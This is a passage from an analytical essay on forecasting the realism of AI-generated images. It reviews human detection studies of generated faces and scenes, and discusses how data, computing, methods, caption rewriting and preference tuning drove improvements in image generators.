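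The same theory explains why pairs are easier. Suppose each picture gives the viewer an impression of fakeness. The impressions vary from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 1 and average d′ higher for generated pictures. A viewer who judges one picture at a time does best with a cut-off halfway between the two averages, and scores Φ(d′/2). (Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.) With a pair, the viewer needs no cut-off and compares the two impressions. The difference between them averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, because both pictures contribute variation, so the score is Φ(d′/√2).

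A viewer with a d′ of 1 scores 69% on single pictures and 76% on pairs, and a viewer with a d′ of 0.51 scores 60% and 64%. In Mai and colleagues' voice study, accuracy rose from 70% on single clips to 86% on pairs, partly because of the format. A forecaster who compares a paired result from one year with a single-image result from the next will see a difference even if the generators did not change.

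### Faces from GANs

The HYPE benchmark (2019) was an early attempt to make human judgement of GAN images repeatable. It scored a generator either by how often people misjudged its images or by how long they had to look at an image to tell whether it was real.

Viewers could still identify generated faces fairly well at that time. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of nine earlier studies of faces. In one, Hulzebosch and colleagues (2020) measured an average accuracy of 67.6% on faces from four older generators, including Progressive GAN (2017) and StyleGAN (2018). Accuracy fell to about chance with StyleGAN2 (2019), for which Nightingale and Farid (2022) measured 48.2% among 315 people. In a separate experiment, other participants rated the generated faces as more trustworthy than the real ones.

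The list also shows why studies should be compared with caution. Its averages for untrained viewers of StyleGAN2 faces range from 44.2% to 59.7%, and Guo and colleagues themselves measured about 57%. StyleGAN2 did not change between these tests, so the spread of some 15 points must come from which faces the researchers picked, who looked at them and how the task worked. A 10-point difference between two studies of different generators may therefore have nothing to do with the generators.

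Some of the StyleGAN2 results were below the 50% that guessing would average in the long run. Lago and colleagues (2022) reported in *More Real Than Real* that people judged StyleGAN2 faces to be real more often than actual photographs. In signal detection terms, d′ was negative, meaning that viewers noticed a difference between the two kinds of face but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller and colleagues (2023) asked why people in some StyleGAN2 studies judged generated faces to be real more often than real ones, while people in others only failed to tell them apart. They pointed to race, because StyleGAN2 had learned mostly from photographs of White people and the earlier studies had used different racial mixtures of faces. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, *AI faces seem realer than real*, people in Miller and colleagues' own experiment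 perceived White generated faces as more human than real ones. Miller and colleagues explain this by the generator's tendency to produce faces close to the average of those it learned from, which people take for real because they look familiar and unremarkable.

The effect may not carry over to other generators. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) describes a test with diffusion-generated faces from four ethnic groups. Viewers called the real faces real more often than they did the generated ones, and rated the real faces as less distinctive. The test differed from Miller's in both the generator and the mix of faces, so we can't tell which difference removed the effect.

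### A 2026 study of a probably much older generator

Dunn, White and colleagues (2026), in *Too good to be true*, tested whether an exceptional memory for faces helps people spot generated ones. They compared 36 "super-recognisers", people who score in the top tier of face-recognition tests, with 89 other volunteers. According to Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, each participant judged 200 faces one at a time. Half were photographs of White men and women, and half were generated faces that matched them in gender, posture and expression. The super-recognisers got 57.3% right and the others 50.7%.

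Dolan notes that the volunteers who scored 50.7% were highly motivated and above average at recognising faces, though news coverage tends to present them as ordinary people. Ordinary viewers did worse. Dunn and colleagues say that super-recognisers beat the motivated group by 7% and a typical sample by 15%. The 7% is in percentage points. If the 15% is too, the typical sample scored about 42%, which looks like hyperrealism again.

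Two features of the study limit its use for measuring progress. The researchers had already removed faces with obvious flaws, as Gilbert (2026) explains in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, so the scores apply to a generator's better output. The generator may also have been old. Gilbert quotes the researchers on "the most advanced face-generation systems", but ANU Reporter's article of the same title credits its sample faces to PNAS, the journal that published Nightingale and Farid's StyleGAN2 study. If the test faces came from that study too, the 50.7% reported in 2026 is another measurement of a 2019 generator and belongs at 2019 on a chart of generators.

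The researchers ran the faces through neural networks trained to recognise people, which place each face in a mathematical space according to its features. The generated faces clustered near the centre, among the most average faces. Super-recognisers used this as a clue and tended to call such faces generated, while the other volunteers ignored it and often assumed that older-looking faces were real. Combining the answers of eight super-recognisers clearly raised their accuracy, but combining answers from the other group didn't help, because pooling cancels random mistakes but not those that come from a shared mistaken rule.

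### Newer generators, easier portraits

Guo and colleagues tested text-to-image generators on the older task of making portraits. They recruited 524 people online and assigned each to one of five generators. Before any training, each person judged ten single images and ten pairs. The real photographs all came from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a collection of portraits from Flickr that Nvidia's researchers had assembled for StyleGAN.

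| Generator | Release year | Type | Accuracy, single images | Accuracy, pairs | Pairs, as predicted from single images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2019 | GAN | 57% | 62% | 60% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | GAN | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | GAN | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | Diffusion model | 89% | 95% | 96% |
| GPT-5 (image generation in ChatGPT) | 2025 | Multimodal model | 78% | 85% | 87% |

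The accuracies combine the two groups that later received different training. The last column gives predictions from the formula for pairs, assuming that viewers had no response bias. The predictions are close, so the table effectively contains one ranking, measured twice with different images.

That ranking is almost the reverse of what we would expect if generators were improving, since the oldest was the hardest to detect and the newest two were the easiest. A forecaster who used these five accuracies to measure realism would conclude that generated portraits became less realistic from 2019 to 2024 and then recovered slightly.

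Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found the same high accuracy with a different method. From August 2025 to January 2026, 1,664 volunteers each judged 20 portraits, half from FFHQ and the rest from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85.2%. Viewers on phones correctly identified 88% of the Imagen 3 portraits and 80% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits. The ChatGPT figure is close to what Guo and colleagues measured with ChatGPT portraits made about the same time, so either result is less likely to be a fluke.

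Both results need some caution. Guo and colleagues' main test used 30 generated faces per generator. Twenty were used in the pairs, which left ten for the single-image questions, or five before training and five after if they were split evenly. A different five faces, or different participants, might have changed a score by several points. The two groups that judged GPT-5 scored 75.1% and 82.0% before training, when they differed only in their members.

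Viewers' age matters even more. In Kim and Kim's test, accuracy on phones fell by 0.6 points for each year of age, or about 24 points between a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old. That difference is larger than most gaps between neighbouring generators in the table. Participants found the test through social media and received a playful title for their score, so the test probably attracted people who expected to do well.

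### Why the newer portraits were easier

Guo and colleagues' own explanation is style. They catalogued the visible faults in 100 images from each generator. More than half of the portraits from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 looked overly perfect and idealised, and none of those from the three GANs did. The GPT-5 portraits had no faults in teeth, eyes, ears, glasses or clothing. Viewers still identified most of them, presumably because a flawless look is visible at once while a mismatched earring takes some searching. (One person labelled all the images from a given generator, so some differences in the catalogue may be between labellers, although a co-author checked them.)

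Kim and Kim's volunteers gave similar reasons. Those who said they had looked at texture scored 4 points higher than those who hadn't, after adjustment for age, sex and other strategies, and those who had noticed a painting-like appearance scored 2.4 points higher. Companies may be producing this look deliberately through preference tuning. If so, detection accuracy partly reflects what developers aim for, and could fall quickly if they changed their aim.

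Prompts can suppress some of the polish. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, used Midjourney v7 to make pictures of men and women from the captions of real photographs. He chose a "raw" setting that reduces the generator's usual styling, ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic result. His 165 participants averaged 54% accuracy, which shows that text-to-image generators of 2025 could make convincing pictures of people. The study doesn't show how much of the difference came from the prompts and how much from the selection, and Pavão says that many of the rejected pictures looked artificial.

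*AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) reports that new images of well-known people from ChatGPT and DALL·E also passed as real photographs, even though the researchers did not let participants use phones and showed the faces at a reasonable size.

Using FFHQ for all the real photographs may have made the newer generators look worse than they are. StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 were trained on FFHQ, so their faces have the same framing, lighting and snapshot quality as the real photographs. Portraits from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 have a different style. Viewers could score well on these by telling the two styles apart, even if they couldn't recognise a generated portrait elsewhere.

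Kim and Kim's method removes part of this problem. They gave each generator a real FFHQ portrait, had it write a prompt to recreate the picture, and used that prompt to generate the fake. The real and generated sets therefore contained similar people in similar poses, and accuracy was still 85%. But the method does not match sharpness, colour or skin texture. A fairer test would compare the generated portraits with retouched studio photographs as well as snapshots. If accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5 dropped from 89% to 60%, it would mean that polish had helped viewers tell these two collections apart but was little use for telling generated portraits from real ones in general.

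Viewers may also have learned. By late 2025 many people had seen hundreds of pictures from ChatGPT and few, if any, that they knew to be from StyleGAN2. In Kim and Kim's phone group, performance correlated positively with how often people encountered AI images (rank correlation 0.25) and more strongly with how confident they felt of detecting them (0.41). Guo and colleagues found that viewers aged 18 to 24 had an advantage, especially on the three newest generators.

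The evidence for learning is weaker than it looks, though. One of those three generators is GRAM-HD, a research system whose pictures few participants would have seen before, so the younger viewers' advantage can't all come from familiarity with particular products. *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from prior knowledge. People who called themselves unfamiliar, semi-familiar and highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.1%, 51.0% and 51.9%. Kim and Kim also point out that one round of testing can't show improvement over time. Measuring learning would require showing the same images to comparable viewers every year.

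Style and the choice of real photographs seem to be the main reasons, and viewers' experience may also contribute. The sequence in the table doesn't mean that the technology got worse. Realism depends on what the generator can do, what its developers and users ask it to do, and what the viewer compares the images with. Only the generator's ability is likely to follow a trend.

The newest generator in these tests is the one available in ChatGPT after GPT-5's release in August 2025. None is from 2026, so a forecaster has to leave the latest part of any human-detection series blank.

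### Landscapes, rooms and mixed pictures

Roca and colleagues (2025) ran one of the larger recent tests, an online game called Real or Not. More than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements and were right 62% of the time. With that many judgements, chance can't explain why they did better than guessing. But a large number of judgements doesn't make a result apply to other pictures if the ones tested were few or unusual.

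A smaller study shows how serious this can be. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, asked 104 people to judge 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Of these, 25 were photographs and five came from each of five generators. Accuracy was 63.7% across real and generated images together, although the abstract gives this figure as the share of generated images that people identified. The researchers estimated how similar answers about the same picture were, and found that their 5,200 judgements carried about as much information as 197 independent ones.

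Accuracy differed greatly between the generators. Participants correctly identified 87% of the pictures from Kolors as generated, but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev (2024). They also mistook 41% of the real photographs for generated ones, so they judged FLUX.1-dev's pictures to be real more often than they did the photographs. Their average confidence on FLUX.1-dev's pictures was 65 out of 100, only slightly lower than for the other generators, and the more confident they were about FLUX.1-dev's pictures, the more often they were wrong.

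Five pictures are too few to call FLUX.1-dev hyperrealistic in general. The researchers chose which generated images to use, and some prompts ended in a made-up camera file name to encourage a photographic look. The real pictures came from Unsplash and Pixabay, which supply free images for publication, and many such photographs are polished. Participants who treated perfection as a sign of AI would have misjudged these photographs. That fits the suspicion that snapshots from Flickr made polished portraits too easy to detect.

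Studies also differ on whether faces are harder to judge than other subjects. Cooke and colleagues had 1,276 people judge media in a setting similar to a social media feed. Accuracy was 46.6% for faces and 54.7% for landscapes, and faces remained harder after they controlled for the generator. Högemann and colleagues cite the opposite result from Lu and colleagues (2023), whose test used 50 participants and pictures from Midjourney V5. Accuracy in that test was about 65% for pictures of people and 56.5% for landscapes.

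When a paper gives separate accuracies for real and generated pictures, a forecaster can calculate an approximate d′. The table gives this value for seven tests of mixed difficulty. The rates for the tests by Pocol and Kamali come from Högemann and colleagues' summary, and those for Kim and Kim follow from their published averages.

| Study | Pictures | Generated, called generated | Real, called generated | Approximate d′ |
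|---|---|---|---|---|
| Högemann and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev only | Landscapes, buildings, interiors | 29% | 41% | −0.3 |
| Cooke and colleagues | Images, audio and video | 39% | 35% | 0.1 |
| Pavão | Men and women | 52% | 44% | 0.2 |
| Pocol and colleagues (2024) | People | 53% | 32% | 0.5 |
| Högemann and colleagues, all generators | Landscapes, buildings, interiors | 68% | 41% | 0.7 |
| Kamali and colleagues (2025) | People, alone and in groups | 76% | 26% | 1.3 |
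| Kim and Kim | Portraits | 85% | 14% | 2.1 |

These values are calculated from group averages, which usually makes d′ a little too low because some viewers lean towards "real" and others towards "generated". They are still accurate enough to show that the studies differ in sensitivity as well as accuracy. There is no clear trend with the age of the generators. Pavão tested systems available in 2025, as did Kim and Kim, but the two studies' values are near opposite ends of the table.

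### What the pooled reviews add

A meta-analysis combines many studies into one estimate. One, *As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5% across all media and 53.2% for images (95% interval 42% to 65%). Because the interval for images includes 50%, the paper concluded that people perform at chance level. Another, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), pooled 36 studies of still faces only, with 13,197 participants. It found an accuracy of 56.1% and concluded that people do better than chance.

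The two reviews' estimates are only 3 points apart, and the second lies well inside the first one's interval, although the reviews sound contradictory. Stockner and colleagues' sample of studies allowed a more precise average. For a forecast, that precision matters less than the large differences they found between studies. Publication year, the type of fake and the way participants answered explained some of these differences. An average over StyleGAN2, diffusion models and various older methods isn't a measure of how detectable any one of them is. Guo and colleagues' results ran from 57% to 89% in a single experiment, so 56.1% would be a poor prediction for the next generator tested.

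The two reviews also cannot be treated as two points in a series, because they cover overlapping literature, much of it on StyleGAN2. The later review has the higher figure, so reading the two as a trend would lead to the conclusion that fakes are becoming easier to detect.

### What viewers can learn

When untrained viewers score near 50% at telling generated faces from photographs, the faces may contain no visible clues, or the viewers may not know where to look. Training studies can distinguish between these explanations, because training wouldn't help if the faces contained no visible clues.

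In most experiments, training helps somewhat. Diel and colleagues found an average of 65.1% for experiments with feedback, AI assistance or similar support, and Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% for experiments that tried to improve detection. Nightingale and Farid's participants reached 59% on StyleGAN2 faces with training, compared with 48.2% for an untrained group. But Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2023) found no significant improvement on faces from the same generator.

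Super-recognisers seem to benefit more than others from training. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025) describes a brief lesson with GAN faces, and the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* reports that super-recognisers scored 64% afterwards and typical viewers 51%. The lesson taught people to look for rendering mistakes such as misaligned teeth and mismatched earrings, so it may be of little use against generators that no longer make these mistakes.

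Guo and colleagues compared a lesson on faults in general with a lesson on the faults of the generator that participants were about to see. Each lesson consisted of a short video and practice questions with explanations. The table gives participants' accuracy on single images before and after each lesson.

| Generator | General lesson | Lesson on this generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
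| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

A video a few minutes long can teach people to spot clues even in StyleGAN2 faces, which many untrained people can't tell from photographs at all. Some of the gain may come from practice, since every participant received one of the two lessons and there was no untrained group for comparison. But practice alone can't explain why the specific lesson worked so much better for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5.

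The general lesson lowered accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Viewers still caught the fakes, as they had more than 90% of the time before the lesson, but they mistook many more real photographs for generated ones. The lesson made them more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. It also reduced accuracy on real photographs with StyleGAN3 and GPT-5. Measuring only the share of fakes caught would not have revealed these drops in accuracy on real photographs.

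The gains persisted five months later, when 342 of the participants repeated the test and accuracy had not fallen significantly in any of the 20 combinations of generator, lesson and format. They saw the same images as before, so memory may have helped, but results on new images were similar. The lessons are less certain to help with images from a new generator. Viewers in 2026 who have learned to distrust perfect skin would be at a disadvantage if a generator added pores and bad lighting.

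### Growing suspicion

In laboratory tests, people have mostly tended to judge items as real. Stockner and colleagues found higher accuracy on real faces than on generated ones, and Cooke and colleagues' participants correctly identified 64.6% of authentic items but only 38.8% of synthetic ones. People who spend their time looking for fakes seem to tend towards judging items as fake.

Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members debate whether pictures and videos are real. Some posters already know the answer and want to test the others. Twelve hours after each post, a bot publishes the community's overall estimate and, for these test posts, the answer. Elmas compared the estimates with the answers for 285 test posts from about a year of activity.

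The community was right 72.3% of the time. It caught 95 of the 119 generated items (a hit rate of 80%) and wrongly labelled 55 of the 166 real ones as generated (a false-alarm rate of 33%), which gives a d′ of about 1.3. Members could read each other's arguments and sometimes traced an item to its source, so these results are not directly comparable with those of a person working alone from just the picture.

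Over the year, the odds that the community would call a real item generated rose by about 16% a month, or roughly fivefold over eleven months. Its accuracy on generated items improved at a similar rate, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Elmas writes in the introduction that accuracy declined, but the overall decline was not significant (p = 0.22) because the two changes nearly cancelled out. This pattern fits a growing bias towards calling items generated, with little change in sensitivity.

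The posts may have changed as well. People who want to fool a forum have a reason to look for real photographs that seem fake, and they may have become better at finding them. Newer generators probably produced some of the later fakes, but the data don't identify which. Either way, a forecast based on the forum can depend on the choice of statistic. For the same members over the same months, the share of generated items they caught, taken alone, suggests that fakes were getting easier to recognise, while the share of real items they got right suggests that fakes had become so good that people no longer trusted photographs.

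## Working out what caused the gains

A trend continues only while its causes do. Suppose generated images improved for five years because developers used ten times as much computing for each new generator as for the last. The improvement can continue for as long as they can afford the next tenfold increase. If the images improved because developers corrected bad captions in the training data, most of the gain was a one-off, because accurate captions need no further correction. Progress could look the same up to today in both cases and very different afterwards.

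Most of the gains since 2014 came from changes in four things: training data, computing power, method (how the network was designed and trained) and objective (what the training rewarded). Developers usually changed several at once, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that varied one and held the others fixed.

### Data

Progressive GAN (2017) learned from the 30,000 portraits in CelebA-HQ, and StyleGAN (2018) from the 70,000 in FFHQ. Stable Diffusion (2022) learned from parts of LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion captioned images on the web. LAION-5B is about 84,000 times the size of FFHQ.

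The 84,000-fold increase in training images didn't improve portraits. Borji found Stable Diffusion's faces less convincing than StyleGAN's. The generator learned to draw dogs, kitchens and street scenes from the extra images, and learned which words go with them from the captions.

The amount of data a generator can use depends on its size. In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained six text-to-image models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They found that a fixed amount of computing gives the best results with about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual figure for language models. Their system turns a 512 × 512 picture into 1,024 tokens, so the largest model needed about 390 million pictures. They had only 100 million and used each one nearly four times.

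The choice of training images matters as well as their number. Esser, Kulal and colleagues removed sexual images, near-duplicates and images that an automatic rating system scored as unattractive from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3 (*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, 2024). The last filter probably biased the generator towards polished pictures before anyone had tuned it to human preferences.

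### Computing

StyleGAN took about a week to train on eight Nvidia V100 chips, or about 1,340 GPU-hours. Stability AI reported using 150,000 GPU-hours, about 110 times as many, to train the first Stable Diffusion on newer A100 chips.

Comparing hours understates the difference because the later chips were faster. If both runs achieved 30% of their chips' top speed, with StyleGAN at standard precision and Stable Diffusion at half precision, StyleGAN used about 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and Stable Diffusion about 5 × 10²². That would be around a 2,000-fold increase in less than four years.

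Esser and colleagues also give 5 × 10²² operations for the largest model in their 2024 scaling study. On this rough estimate, Stability AI's computing per model hardly grew between 2022 and 2024. Yet on GenEval, the benchmark of short prompts, they list 43% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 68% for their largest model before preference tuning. The estimate for the first Stable Diffusion could be wrong by a factor of two or three, and the 2024 figure may leave out later training on larger pictures, but computing still can't account for most of the 25-point gain.

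Companies rarely publish such figures for their commercial generators, so nobody outside can extend this series reliably to the newest ones.

### What ten times the computing buys

In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), Peebles and Xie trained 12 diffusion transformers on ImageNet for 400,000 steps each. They varied the size of the network and the size of the patches it divides the compressed image into. Smaller patches produce more tokens, which require more computation. Each cell below gives the computation for one pass through the network, in billions of operations (gigaflops), followed by the FID.

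| Network | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (33 million parameters) | 0.36; FID 153.6 | 1.41; FID 100.4 | 6.06; FID 68.4 |
| Base (130 million) | 1.42; FID 122.7 | 5.56; FID 68.4 | 23.0; FID 43.5 |
| Large (458 million) | 5.01; FID 118.9 | 19.7; FID 45.6 | 80.7; FID 23.3 |
| Extra large (675 million) | 7.39; FID 106.4 | 29.1; FID 43.0 | 118.6; FID 19.5 |

A straight line fitted to these results on logarithmic scales gives roughly FID = 138 × G^−0.36, where G is gigaflops per pass. On this fit, ten times the computing multiplies FID by about 0.43. Peebles and Xie published no formula of their own.

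"Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers" concludes that networks with similar gigaflops get similar FIDs. In its example, the small network with 256 tokens and the base network with 64 both score 68.4. But the large network with 16 tokens uses nearly as much computing and scores much worse, at 118.9, because a bigger network can't make up for cutting the picture into pieces that are too coarse.

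Longer training also helped less than the formula suggests. Tripling the largest network's training from 2.35 million steps to 7 million lowered its FID only from 10.67 to 9.62. Extra computing during generation didn't make up for a smaller network either. The large network with 1,000 denoising steps used five times as much computing per picture as the extra-large one with 128, and still did worse.

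Liang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers*, fitted explicit formulas for text-to-image models. They chose six budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, trained networks of several sizes on each, and kept the best result per budget. With $C$ as the number of operations, these best results gave

$$L = 2.3943\,C^{-0.0273}, \qquad \text{FID} = 2.2566\times10^{6}\,C^{-0.234}$$

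$L$ is the training loss, the average squared error of the network's predictions. They then trained a model of about a billion parameters with 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, 250 times the largest budget in the fit, and both its loss and its FID came out close to the predictions. The formulas give these values:

| Operations | Loss | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.772 | 138 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.725 | 81 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.681 | 47 |
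| 10²¹ | 0.640 | 27 |
| 10²² | 0.600 | 16 |

Each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by 6% and FID by 42%, so halving FID takes about 19 times the computing. The first increase in the table lowers FID by 57 points, while the last lowers it by only 11 and takes a thousand times as much computing. The last row is beyond the range that Liang and colleagues tested. They also calculate FID with features from CLIP instead of Inception, so their values aren't comparable with those of Peebles and Xie.

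A pure power law can't hold indefinitely, because it implies that enough computing would reduce the loss to zero. The same noisy image could have come from many different pictures, so even a perfect network makes errors when it predicts what the noise has hidden. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) therefore adds a floor of 0.015 and fits the loss as 0.3675 × F^−0.014 + 0.015, where F is the number of operations. Ten times the computing lowers the part of the loss above the floor by only 3%.

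Chickering and colleagues also fitted curves with a floor to the loss and to measures such as FID, over computing budgets from 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations. A floor reduces the improvement predicted from more computing. If FID is 25 and computing rises tenfold, Liang and colleagues' exponent predicts an FID of about 15 without a floor, but about 19 with a floor of 10, because only the 15 points above the floor shrink.

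The studies disagree on how to divide additional computing between a larger network and more data. For ten times the computing, Liang and colleagues recommend a network 3.7 times as large and 2.7 times as much data. Chickering and colleagues, who used more computing and compared more closely matched models, recommend increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They also found that the best split depends on the measure. Achieving a low FID required data to grow faster than the network, while improving an automatic score for how well the picture matches the prompt required the network to grow faster.

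None of these formulas predicts whether people will mistake a generated picture for a photograph. Esser and colleagues came closest to human judgement. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that the loss on held-out images fell smoothly, with no sign of levelling off. Models with a lower loss also did better on GenEval and in human preference tests, but the paper gave no fitted formula. Raters comparing its models with rival generators judged prompt following, attractiveness and spelling, but not whether the pictures looked real.

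Their GenEval results still allow a rough estimate of how much computing the gains took. At 512 × 512 pixels, the score rose from 58% with 18 layers to 68% with 38. They widened the networks in proportion to depth, so the number of parameters grows with the cube of the depth, and the larger network has about 9 times as many. If both networks trained on the same number of images, the 10-point gain took about 9 times the computing.

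### Better methods at equal computing

Peebles and Xie also compared four ways of feeding the step number and category into their largest network. Three of these used almost the same amount of computing, about 119 gigaflops per pass, but their FIDs were 35.2, 25.2 and 19.5. Based on the slope fitted above, switching from the worst of these three to the best improved FID as much as using about five times the computing would.

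Guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt or category, lowered the finished model's FID from 9.62 to 2.27 with no extra training, whereas training for 17.5 times as long had only halved it. However, guidance doubles the computation needed to make each picture.

Newer methods don't always bring gains of that size. Esser and colleagues tried 61 variants of the diffusion training procedure, keeping the network and data constant. Their best-ranked variant had an FID of 45.8 on ImageNet, compared with 48.4 for the procedure from the original latent diffusion work. On a set of captioned web pictures, the two scored 89.9 and 90.3.

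"Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis" reported further gains from a better compressor. A latent diffusion model can't produce detail that its compressor can't restore. Real photographs that were compressed and rebuilt had an FID (lower is better) of 2.41 with the 4 numbers per grid position that Stable Diffusion used, and 1.06 with 16. But the richer format was also harder to learn and improved results only in larger networks, so the gains from better methods and more computing can't always be counted separately.

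The evidence that diffusion beat GANs at equal computing is weaker than the history suggests. On ImageNet at 256 × 256, Peebles and Xie's best diffusion model had an FID of 2.27 (lower is better), and StyleGAN-XL, a GAN from 2022, had 2.30. At 512 × 512 the GAN was ahead, 2.41 to 3.04. Stein and colleagues showed that FID tends to favour GANs, so people might have preferred the diffusion model's pictures. But GANs were still improving with more computing. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) fits FID ≈ 3.52 × 10⁵ × C^−0.456, with C in billions of operations over the whole training run, so ten times the computing multiplies FID by 0.35.

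That slope is steeper than either of those for diffusion transformers, but the slopes can't be compared directly because the groups used different data and counted operations differently. Diffusion's main advantage may have been its stable training, which made large text-to-image models practical, rather than better use of each operation.

### Rewritten captions

Web captions often name the main subject and leave out the background, the colours and the positions of objects. A generator trained on them has little chance to learn what "to the left of" means. OpenAI's researchers addressed this for DALL·E 3 (2023) by having a model write fuller captions for the training images.

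Esser and colleagues tested the effect of model-written captions by training the same network twice for 250,000 steps, once with the original captions and once with half of them replaced by model-written ones. The overall GenEval score rose from 43.3% to 49.8%. The score for positions rose from 6.5% to 18% and for counting from 33% to 42%, while the score for colours fell from 71.5% to 68.1%. They kept half of the original captions because the captioning model might not recognise some of the things in the pictures.

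The 6.5-point gain is nearly two-thirds of the gain from using 9 times the computing in the rough calculation above, not counting the computing needed to write the captions. Most of the improvement is in how closely the images follow the prompts. A forecaster should expect a smaller gain from the next round of rewriting, because the captions now include most of the information that was missing.

### How preference tuning works

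In direct preference optimisation, the version of preference tuning that Esser and colleagues used, each training example is a pair of pictures for one prompt, a preferred one $x^w$ and a rejected one $x^l$. The program adds noise to both. For each picture it measures how well the model being tuned predicts the noise, compared with a frozen copy of the original:

$$\Delta = \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2 - \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\rVert^2$$

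$$L = -\log \sigma\left(-\beta\,(\Delta^w - \Delta^l)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to the original. The loss falls when the model gets better at denoising the preferred picture than the rejected one, so training makes pictures like the preferred one more likely.

Preference tuning takes little training. Esser and colleagues tuned their 8-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps, compared with 500,000 in the main scaling runs, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Raters preferred the tuned model on both quality and prompt following, and its GenEval score rose from 68% to 71%. *SPROUT* (2026) calls preference tuning a standard approach for text-to-image models. Developers often replace the human raters with a reward model, a network trained to predict which pictures people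 will like. Most of the remaining cost is in generating enough pictures to score.

### Why better-liked pictures can be easier to spot

The formula doesn't require the preferred picture to look like a photograph. If raters choose the portrait with smoother skin 60% of the time, tuning can turn that mild preference into smooth skin on nearly every portrait. Each portrait may be more attractive than before, but they now share a look that viewers can learn to recognise at once. This would explain why Guo and colleagues found so many overly perfect faces among portraits from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5.

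Reward models can exaggerate the problem. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* reports the bias its title describes, and *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) found that existing preference-optimisation methods produced oversaturated, generic pictures. Its raters preferred more photographic results to the "AI look". Tuning can evidently push pictures beyond what people like, as well as beyond what they find realistic.

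The generated pictures' uniform polish seems a better explanation than beauty for why people can identify them, but the evidence is indirect. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) also describes an experiment in which people briefly saw real faces and were told that some might be generated. They were more likely to judge the attractive ones real, so beauty alone probably doesn't make generated pictures recognizable. A direct test would take portraits made by one generator before and after preference tuning, mix each set with the same photographs, and compare how accurately people detect the generated ones.

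Developers can also tune models towards realism. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) treats real images as the preferred examples and generated or altered ones as the rejected examples. In a user study, the tuned model beat the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in 73% of anime comparisons and 73% of concept art comparisons. Neither category is photographic, so the result doesn't show that the tuned model's portraits would fool more people. But it suggests that developers can change what they tune for without giving up general quality. Since tuning takes so few steps, the look of generated portraits could change much faster than the underlying networks.

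### Which drivers can continue

Data is unlikely to be the first limit. At 200 tokens per parameter and 512 × 512 pixels, one pass through a collection the size of LAION-5B would be enough to train a model of about 30 billion parameters. That would take around 10²⁴ operations, 20 times as many as Stable Diffusion 3. Repeating the images would provide enough data for an even larger model. Chickering and colleagues say that diffusion models tolerate repetition much better than language models, and their largest model went through its images nearly eight times by the end of training. They didn't compare this with training on the same number of images without repeats, so how much repetition affected their results is unknown.

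In the same study, the best number of images per parameter at 768 × 768 was about a sixth of the number at 256 × 256, because each larger picture contains more tokens. Chickering and colleagues conclude that computing power, rather than data, limits training at high resolution. These figures are only a guide, because this part of the study used models of at most 500 million parameters and filtering would remove many of LAION-5B's images.

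The law may restrict data before developers run out of it. Getty Images sued Stability AI in 2023 for using its photographs. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled mostly for Stability AI. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain, so the judgment didn't settle whether training on unlicensed pictures is lawful. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over images of their characters.

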